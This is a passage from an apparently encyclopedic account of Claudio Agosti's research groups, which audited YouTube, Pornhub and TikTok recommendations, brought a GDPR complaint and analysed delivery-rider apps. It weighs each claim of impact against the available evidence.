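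The study shows that people who opened the same video got noticeably different lists. Some of the difference came from interface language, as certain videos went only to people with English browsers. The researchers did not repeat visits with identical browsers, so they could not measure how much the lists vary by chance or time of day. They also did not examine the videos' content, so "filter bubble" here means only that the lists differed, not that people saw opinions they already held. They called the work a proof of concept and did not generalise from it.

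A later audit, led from the University of Illinois and UN Global Pulse, did examine content and found no strong evidence that YouTube promoted anti-vaccine videos during the pandemic, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2023). The two results are compatible, because an algorithm can give each user a different list without leading them towards misinformation.

### Studying platforms or people

On the day of the test, the researchers also queried YouTube's official API for videos related to the five BBC videos. For volunteers logged into a Google account, only 11% of the recommended videos appeared in the API's results. No participant received the same list that the API returned.

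The limited size of the API's list explains part of the gap. The team made one request per language and received 50 videos each time, so the list had at most 250 entries, however many different videos the volunteers saw. But the limit doesn't explain why the list also lacked some of the videos that YouTube recommended most often. Sanna and colleagues said the list represented an ideal user who is hard to find in reality, and argued that researchers can't use it to draw conclusions about personalisation.

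Agosti wrote that institutes relying on data from companies end up analysing how people interact with each other and with content, which is "a way to study people, and not platforms". If a company tells researchers how often users shared each video, for example, the researchers can learn what users like to share, but not which videos the algorithm had shown them. Such data tends to make the spread of misinformation look like the users' doing. A company can also restrict its API whenever it likes, as Facebook had already done.

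The two are hard to separate in practice, because recommendations depend partly on what a person has watched before. Sanna and colleagues recognised this and suggested using volunteers to establish that personalisation exists, and fabricated profiles to test particular causes such as political preference. Agosti's distrust also had a limit, since his own Italian study had relied on Facebook's API for its list of published posts.

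Other researchers have since made a similar complaint about the data that European law requires platforms to share. In the European Research Council's *What users see*, the head of a project on recommender systems says that access to public posts and replies covers only "a thin slice" of what matters, and that researchers need to see what the algorithms show individual users.

### A hundred volunteers on Pornhub

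Giulia Corona, a student at the Politecnico di Milano who wanted to write a thesis on Pornhub's algorithm, came up with the idea for the Pornhub project. Agosti had meant to look at other platforms, but found Pornhub's pages easier to collect than social media pages. He recalled a European politician asking him why anyone should investigate the site, since people might like its personalisation. He answered that an algorithm nobody examines has a large influence on people's sexuality and identity.

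On 19 January 2020 the team invited Reddit users to install an extension and perform the same actions within 24 hours:

1. Open Pornhub's homepage.
2. Open the page of recommended videos.
3. Open a video that had been on the site for 11 years.
4. Return to the page of recommended videos.
5. Open a video uploaded the day before.
6. Return to the homepage.

The extension recorded the videos on each page, including the eight suggestions below the old and new videos. More than a hundred people took part, and Tracking Exposed kept the 87 sequences in which every step was complete and in order.

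Everyone got the same eight suggestions below the old video. The suggestions below the new one varied with the time of day and fell into eight groups by topic. One volunteer who went through the steps just after midnight and again at three in the afternoon got a different group each time. The homepage and the recommended page hardly changed between the first and second visits. The team reported "many little insights and nothing groundbreaking".

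People who answer a Reddit post asking them to watch pornography with a recording extension are unlikely to be typical users, and Tracking Exposed said the group was too small to be representative. This would be a serious problem for an estimate of how strongly Pornhub personalises an ordinary person's page, but it matters less for the old video, where there was no variation to explain. A greater weakness in that comparison is that the team tested one old video and one new one, which may have differed in more than age.

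### Gender on Pornhub's homepage

In the academic paper on Pornhub, *The platformization of gender and sexual identities*, Rama, Bainotti and colleagues (2022) used these volunteers' data only as background, calling the data "not suitable to draw substantive conclusions". Agosti, Corona and Romano were among the eight authors.

The researchers first loaded Pornhub's homepage 1,600 times without logging in, to learn how it was organised. In February 2021 they created ten accounts, one for each gender identity Pornhub offered at sign-up, including "Couple", "Non-Binary" and "None". They set the sexual interest on all ten to "Girls". Over about a week the software took 490 snapshots of the accounts' homepages, which contained 24,990 video listings including repeats.

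The homepage was the same for every account except in two sections of personal recommendations. In the main one, the accounts for men, women, couples, male same-sex couples and "Other" received largely the same videos. The accounts for trans men, trans women, non-binary people and female same-sex couples received some videos that the first group did not, and did not have the second personalised section.

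The sign-up process also treated heterosexual men's tastes as the default. The site sent men who said they liked men to a separate section, Pornhub Gay, but offered women who said they liked women categories showing heterosexual sex. Rama and colleagues concluded that the site's design and algorithm together reinforce a heteronormative view, which treats heterosexuality and conventional gender roles as normal.

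The evidence about sign-up is stronger, because anyone could check it by filling in the form. The evidence about recommendations comes from one account per identity, all in Italy and with no viewing history. The researchers collected a second set of data a month later, but had to exclude it because Pornhub had changed its homepage. They also wrote that Pornhub tailors recommendations to identity but never to sexual interest. Ten accounts with the same interest can't show that, and the researchers noted that the missing section was present when the stated interest was men, or both. The study didn't measure whether what Pornhub showed changed anyone's idea of sexuality.

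### The GDPR complaint

In 2021 the lawyer Alessandro Polidoro joined the group to turn its findings into a legal case. Agosti said Pornhub's profiling violated Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Whether a list of recommended videos counts as such a decision is debatable.

According to *Personal data or inferred special category data?* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Polidoro also argued in the complaint that users had not consented to tracking and that Pornhub shared their information with other companies owned by its parent, MindGeek, without enough transparency. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about sex life and sexual orientation. The firm saw the case as reopening the question of whether data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact deserve the same protection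 as the fact itself.

In the 2020 test, Tracking Exposed found that Pornhub kept a list of watched videos in the user's browser, which Pornhub could use to infer a preference. But an outside audit can't follow data from one company to another, or establish what legal basis a company claims for using it.

The team sent a preliminary report to the Italian data protection authority in March 2022, according to CCStartup's *Pornhub accused of abusing user data by StopDataPorn* (2023). A parallel complaint was filed in Cyprus, Pornhub's legal base in Europe. StopDataPorn, the campaign that took over the case, made the case public on 29 June 2023. Twelve days later the Italian authority opened an investigation. According to iubenda's *The Italian DPA investigates Pornhub*, the authority gave Pornhub's operator 20 days to explain how it tracked users, on what legal basis, who it shared the data with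 and how it checked ages.

Digital Policy Alert's regulatory database entry *Announced data protection investigation into Pornhub* lists the case as under deliberation. The complaint led a regulator to question Pornhub, but the claim that its profiling is illegal remains an allegation. Agosti later concluded that litigation was too slow a way to change platforms.

### Facebook advertising in the 2021 Dutch election

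Tracking Exposed had first tried to study a Dutch election in 2017. It called the attempt partly a failure because volunteers' Facebook profiles differed too much for a useful comparison. In 2021, the University of Amsterdam combined scraping with opinion research to relate the political advertisements people received to their political preferences.

*Political advertising exposed* (Beraldo, Milan and colleagues, 2021) describes this work, and Agosti was one of its eleven authors. The essay appeared on 11 March 2021, four days before voting began, and the university catalogues it as opinion. It explains a method and its difficulties, and is not evidence that the advertisements changed anyone's vote. In the extension's privacy policy, ALEX promised to stop collecting data by 18 April, keep it for no more than three years and delete a participant's data on request.

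### Training and influence

Much of the research took place in courses. Agosti's team taught at the winter and summer schools that the University of Amsterdam's Digital Methods Initiative runs for people who study platforms. In January 2020 a group of students used the Amazon extension to look for gender bias in search results, compare products offered in California and Missouri, and test whether prices differed between Windows and Mac computers. Agosti remembered 30 students. Opendata, web and dolomites' *ALgorithms EXposed. Investigating Automated Personalization and Filtering for Research and Activism*, which copies the EU's records, lists five Amazon reports with 28 authors in total, consistent with his recollection.

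By his own count, about 250 people had trained since 2019 in week-long programmes held twice a year, and he credited them with at least 20 articles and 11 academic papers. The number of papers is plausible for the project as a whole, but less so for the courses alone. Tracking Exposed's list of academic articles up to May 2021 has eight entries. Agosti co-wrote seven, and Leonardo Sanna, a team member, wrote the eighth. Three date from 2018, before the courses started, and two are opinion pieces. Sanna and Corona had both attended the January 2019 winter school, so the courses did bring in people who later published, though largely with Agosti.

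Agosti's boldest claim of influence is that The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, adopted his team's methodology. In February 2020 the design group Simply Secure ran a workshop on data donation for ALEX. Agosti wrote that a few months later the group advised The Markup on its own data-donation project, Citizen Browser. Simply Secure could well have carried ideas from one project to the other, but the only evidence for the claim is Agosti's own account.

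Other groups were also using data from volunteers to study online platforms. Sanna and colleagues credited a 2018 study of Google search with trying the crowdsourced approach before them. Who Targets Me, a group set up in 2017, built a plug-in that let volunteers donate data about political advertisements on Facebook, according to SIDN Fonds' *Discover who's targeting you with political ads on Facebook, and why*. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, volunteers flagged 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021, in what Mozilla called the largest crowdsourced investigation of YouTube's algorithm. Agosti's team was early, particularly on YouTube, but The Markup could have found the idea in several places.

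## TikTok, AI Forensics and delivery workers, 2021–2026

By about 2021 Agosti had concluded that neither research nor legal complaints were changing how platforms behaved, and he began building an alternative. Marc Faddoul joined Tracking Exposed around then and became its co-director. He had worked as an algorithm designer and then studied YouTube's recommendations at the University of California, Berkeley.

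Their project, YouChoose, let YouTube creators choose the recommendations shown beside their videos. Viewers who installed it saw the creator's choices inside YouTube's own page, though YouTube had not agreed to this. Agosti called the approach adversarial interoperability, which means making a product work with an existing service with or without the consent of the company that runs it.

YouChoose never got beyond a prototype. In his 2023 retrospective, Agosti explained that the group was good at technology and research but not at marketing, and had realized how hard it would be to get people to use the tool. Both video makers and viewers had to adopt it, since a video maker's choices reached only viewers who had installed it. It also gave control to video makers, who may well prefer to recommend more of their own videos, whereas Agosti had argued in his 2018 manifesto that each user should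 control the selection. A team from Berkeley and MIT adopted the prototype for an experiment on recommendations with several hundred participants.

### TikTok in Russia

The group then went back to auditing, but wrote for the international press instead of academic journals and brought in a communications consultant, Louise Doherty. On 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, it won money from the Mozilla Technology Fund to study TikTok. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *One year of holding TikTok accountable*, it planned to look for shadow banning, in which a platform quietly keeps certain videos out of people's feeds.

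On 4 March 2022 Russia made spreading "fake" news about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Two days later TikTok said it was suspending livestreams and new uploads in Russia. Tracking Exposed had already set up automated browsers to compare what TikTok showed people in Russia and Ukraine, and its searches from Russian internet addresses began to fail.

Romano, Faddoul and colleagues (2022), in *TikTok content restriction in Russia*, looked into why. Agosti was one of the five authors. Their software opened TikTok through Russian home internet connections and through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country, and saved the responses from TikTok's servers. On 7 March a search for "Ukraine" or even "music" returned nothing. The next day searches worked again, but the foreign accounts the team opened had no videos. These included the World Health Organization,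 the BBC, the ten most-followed people on TikTok and TikTok's own main account. The Russian state channels RT and Sputnik were still available in Russia, though not in Europe.

The team could tell that TikTok itself was responsible because its servers answered requests from Russia with each account's name and description but not the videos. If the Russian government had blocked the connection, as it had with Facebook, the servers would not have answered.

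The report's most quoted figure, that 95% of the content previously available in Russia had gone, is weaker because Romano and colleagues estimated it without measuring it. They reasoned that Russians made up about 5% of TikTok's users, so everyone else must have made the other 95% of the content. That assumes Russians posted as much per person as other users. The figure also covers everything Russians could have watched, though they had probably spent much of their time on videos in Russian.

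When Euronews asked about the findings, a TikTok spokesperson at first pointed to the statement of 6 March, which mentioned only livestreams and new content (Bateman, 2022, *TikTok's ban on foreign content in Russia*). But TikTok confirmed the block to VICE, saying it did not want to put users or employees at risk under the new law. VICE's *TikTok's Censorship in Russia Is Giving Putin Exactly What He Wants* adds that Russian users had noticed the missing videos within minutes. IET's *TikTok blocks new content uploads in Russia* also mentions that older foreign videos would be unavailable. The block was therefore not much of a secret, and the team's contribution was to document it and show who had imposed it.

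### Pro-war videos and "shadow-promotion"

Romano and colleagues found what looked like a coordinated network of accounts still posting pro-war videos despite the upload ban. One account had gained more than six million views with eight videos. The researchers thought a government propaganda team might be running the network but had no direct evidence.

In April Tracking Exposed published a second report, *Pro-war content dominates on TikTok in Russia* (2022), on videos posted from Russia under a sample of pro-war and anti-war hashtags. According to the report, 58% of these videos supported the war and 42% opposed it before the ban, while 93.5% supported it afterwards. TikTok closed the remaining loopholes on 25 March, which left Russians with an archive of mostly pro-war material and no new content.

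People have since misreported these numbers. Euronews' *Pro-Kremlin propaganda still rife on TikTok despite ban, new report shows* (2022) gives 93% as a share of the war content that Russian users saw, but the team had counted what people posted. Faddoul later told the Mozilla Foundation that most of the content before the ban had been against the war, which contradicts his group's figures.

Tracking Exposed blamed the change on TikTok's failure to enforce its ban. The law is at least as likely a cause, because it came two days before the ban and anyone who posted an anti-war video after that risked prison. Many critics would probably have stopped posting whatever TikTok did. The count cannot show how much each contributed, but it does show that pro-war accounts could still post when TikTok said nobody in Russia could.

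The third report, in August, described TikTok's algorithm promoting content that was supposed to be banned, which the team had not seen in the spring. Tracking Exposed's *Shadow-promotion* (2022) calls this "shadow-promotion". The team opened Sputnik's profile page from a test account in Russia, and the recent videos did not appear. After the team followed Sputnik from that account, a video dated 17 May appeared in the account's For You feed, the stream of recommendations that TikTok shows first.

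"Promotion" is a strong word for this, because the restricted videos appeared only after the test account had asked to follow their publisher. TikTok may have applied its filter to profile pages and forgotten the feed, but the team said it did not know the reason. Some accounts were not restricted at all. Romano told Euronews that the team had found six or seven verified state-controlled ones, "but there are probably more" (Euronews' *TikTok is still promoting banned Russian content to users, says report* (2022)).

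### Did the reports change anything?

Agosti thinks these reports were Tracking Exposed's most effective work. He wrote that they forced TikTok to "change or clarify" its policy each time, prompted six US senators to write to its chief executive, and helped lead to the congressional hearings of 2023.

Good evidence supports the word "clarify". Faddoul said TikTok admitted the foreign block only after journalists began asking about the first report, and the company confirmed it again in a transparency report that June. Simonite (2022) likewise wrote in the Wired article *TikTok's Black Box Obscures Its Role in Russia's War* that TikTok had been quieter about the foreign block than about the upload ban.

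The evidence for "change" is weaker. TikTok closed the upload loopholes ten days after Tracking Exposed asked about them in its first report, so the report may have prompted the move. But a TikTok spokesperson, quoted in Tracking Exposed's *TikTok content restrictions in Russia* (2022), told the Washington Post that the company had made no changes in Russia since 6 March and was still working to enforce the ones it had announced. TikTok also began labelling Russian state media on 11 March, but that was four days before the first report came out, and TikTok (2022) said it had started work on the policy the previous year. TikTok left the foreign block, the group's main finding, in place.

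The six senators cited Tracking Exposed by name in their letter of 17 June, which Senator Lankford's office (2022) published. They repeated the 93% figure and asked whether TikTok would remove Russian state media. Agosti wrote that the letter summoned the chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, to clarify and fix TikTok's policies, but the senators only asked him for answers and information.

The link to the hearings is much weaker. Chew testified in March 2023 before a House committee, not the Senate. The hearing's full title, given in a document from Senator Blackburn's office, refers to Americans' data privacy and protecting children, and does not mention Russia. On the day of the senators' letter about Russia, BuzzFeed News reported that TikTok's engineers in China had repeatedly accessed data on American users. *Blackburn Leads Letter Demanding Answers On TikTok's Backdoor Data Access For Beijing*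 (2022), from Senator Blackburn's office, says that nine senators wrote to Chew about this eleven days later. Three of them had also signed the letter about Russia. Axios' *Washington turns up the heat on TikTok* (2022) describes further demands that summer for the trade regulator and the app stores to act, again over data security. Tracking Exposed gave Congress one more reason to distrust TikTok, but the hearing would very probably have happened without it.

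### The lessons of 2023

Agosti announced in May 2023 that Tracking Exposed was closing, and described what he had learned. He had decided that litigation was too slow. The group had spent two years on two cases, the Pornhub complaint and another against a gig-economy company he did not name, without a conclusive result. He compared this to a game of whack-a-mole "where the mole always wins", because the group could find violations easily, but by the time it had documented one for a court, the platform had changed and a new violation had replaced it.

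Agosti wrote that press coverage had worked better because the group could publish at once and companies had to respond. His claim rests largely on the TikTok reports, which came out when newspapers wanted stories about Russia and the war. He acknowledged that the finding about La Repubblica on Facebook had attracted little attention. The group had not yet invested in communications, which may explain this, but one success in wartime doesn't show how well the method works in general.

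His other main lesson was that the group had tried to do too much. A small team had taken on research, training, legal cases and product development. As late as 2022 it started another tool, Makhno, to check whether a platform had taken content down or blocked it in certain countries. Agosti thought the group had needed to experiment to find out what worked, but he wanted its successor to concentrate on research and technology. The Hermes Center took over Makhno, and Agosti kept the work on social networks that no single company controls, such as Mastodon.

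### AI Forensics

AI Forensics, the successor to Tracking Exposed, says Agosti, Faddoul and Romano founded it in 2021. Agosti wrote that Tracking Exposed ended at the beginning of 2023 and completed its transition to AI Forensics that May. Both accounts can be right, since the founders most likely set up the organisation in 2021 and kept using the old name for two years. The March 2022 report already describes Tracking Exposed as having a legal non-profit registered in France, and AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) calls the change a transition and a rebranding.

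In August 2026 AI Forensics listed Agosti under "Strategy & Advisor", with Faddoul as director and Romano as head of research. On GitHub, Agosti describes himself as a board member. Because he does not run the organisation, the credit for its recent investigations belongs mainly to other people.

Agosti helped set the aims of AI Forensics. He ended the retrospective by saying that the new organisation's work would be based on the principles that algorithms should be explainable, adjustable, accountable and avoidable. He did not define these terms, but "adjustable" and "avoidable" restate his old demand that people be able to control the algorithms that select their news, or do without them. AI Forensics now names only three of the four principles, leaving out "explainable". That is also the hardest to test from outside, because an auditor can see what a platform recommends but has to trust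 the platform's explanation of why.

The group soon extended its methods to generative AI. In 2023 it worked with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, to test how Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, then called Bing Chat, answered questions about elections. Automated browsers sent it questions from several places in Switzerland and Germany, and the two teams and outside experts checked the answers. A third of the answers contained factual errors. The European Commission cited the work in its draft guidelines on protecting elections. The error rate is for a 2023 chatbot and is a poor guide to the much stronger models people use now.

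In January 2026 Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, analysed about 20,000 images generated over a week in late December by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and most of those people appeared to be women. The images were public replies on X, so the share reflects what users there requested as well as what Grok would generate.

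### How long an audit stays valid

Platforms change constantly, which makes them hard to study from outside. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier TikTok audits, none of them by Agosti's groups. The researchers had to keep altering the code because TikTok changed while they were working, and the earlier teams had published too little of their methods and materials to make repetition easy. When the researchers reran the studies, the overall findings had changed significantly.

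Agosti's teams had met the same difficulty with Facebook and Pornhub, and the criticism weakens some of their findings more than others. They observed shadow-promotion during one summer, and it may not have lasted. The finding that TikTok blocked foreign content is much more secure, because the block was all or nothing and TikTok admitted it. Tracking Exposed also published the data and code behind its April count, so others can at least check the arithmetic.

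The closest thing to a reply comes from the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava, where the reproducibility study originated. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first of these audits and found that the auditors mostly used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. The paper proposed adding tests with simulated users, while accepting that small choices, such as session length, can alter the result. It also cited a study in which TikTok explained 34% of its recommendations with "You commented on similar videos", even though the accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have been misled, and Agosti had long argued for collecting the data independently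 for this reason.

Colleagues at the same institute have shown one way to make such a test more reliable. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days and collected 7,095 videos. Each pair had a simulated minor and a simulated adult with the same interests, so any change TikTok made during the test affected both. TikTok did not target formal advertisements at the minors' interests, as the law requires. But it did target promotional videos that fall outside the law's definition of an advertisement, and this targeting was five to eight times stronger than for formal advertisements shown to adults. The sample is small and the result may not last, but the comparison between minors and adults is fair for the period it covers.

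### Delivery riders and Reversing Works

Agosti had wanted for years to study the algorithms used at work in the same way. Delivery companies use them to assign orders and rate couriers, who he thought had more to lose than someone scrolling through a feed. The apps run on phones, and he found that sock puppet accounts were no use for studying them because researchers cannot pose as couriers as easily as they can pose as viewers.

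Agosti and the lawyer Stefano Rossetti began in 2019 by writing a questionnaire that asked delivery riders what violations they faced. Italian journalists helped find people to fill it in, and the group used the answers to decide what to investigate. Gaetano Priori, a mobile security analyst close to the riders' campaign in Turin, then worked on the app. The researchers ran it on a phone they controlled and intercepted its traffic to see what data it sent about a rider and which companies received it.

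The European Trade Union Institute published the results in 2023 as *Exercising workers' rights in algorithmic management systems*, by Priori, Agosti, Joanna Bronowicka and Alessandro Polidoro. The team studied Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery firm Glovo. They found that the app sent riders' locations to outside companies, even when the riders were not working, and that the company kept a score on riders that the riders could not see. The report was also meant to guide unions, which can combine this kind of analysis with workers' right under the GDPR to ask what data a company holds on them.

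That October, Agosti announced an informal group, the Reverse Engineering Task Force, to continue the work. It became Reversing Works. CPDP, a data protection conference, lists him as a speaker affiliated with Reversing Works, the Hermes Center and AI Forensics.

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, largely over the algorithm that rated riders, and another €5 million in November 2024 for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. In the 2024 case, the authority found that Foodinho had passed riders' locations to other companies without telling the riders, including when the app was running in the background and, until August 2023, when it was closed. The authority also banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identities.

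These findings closely match the institute's report, but the case began with press reports that Foodinho had deactivated the account of a rider who died in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. The authority took about two years to reach its decision, which supports Agosti's complaint about the pace of legal action. However, it could order Foodinho to change its practices, whereas TikTok was free to leave most of Tracking Exposed's questions unanswered.
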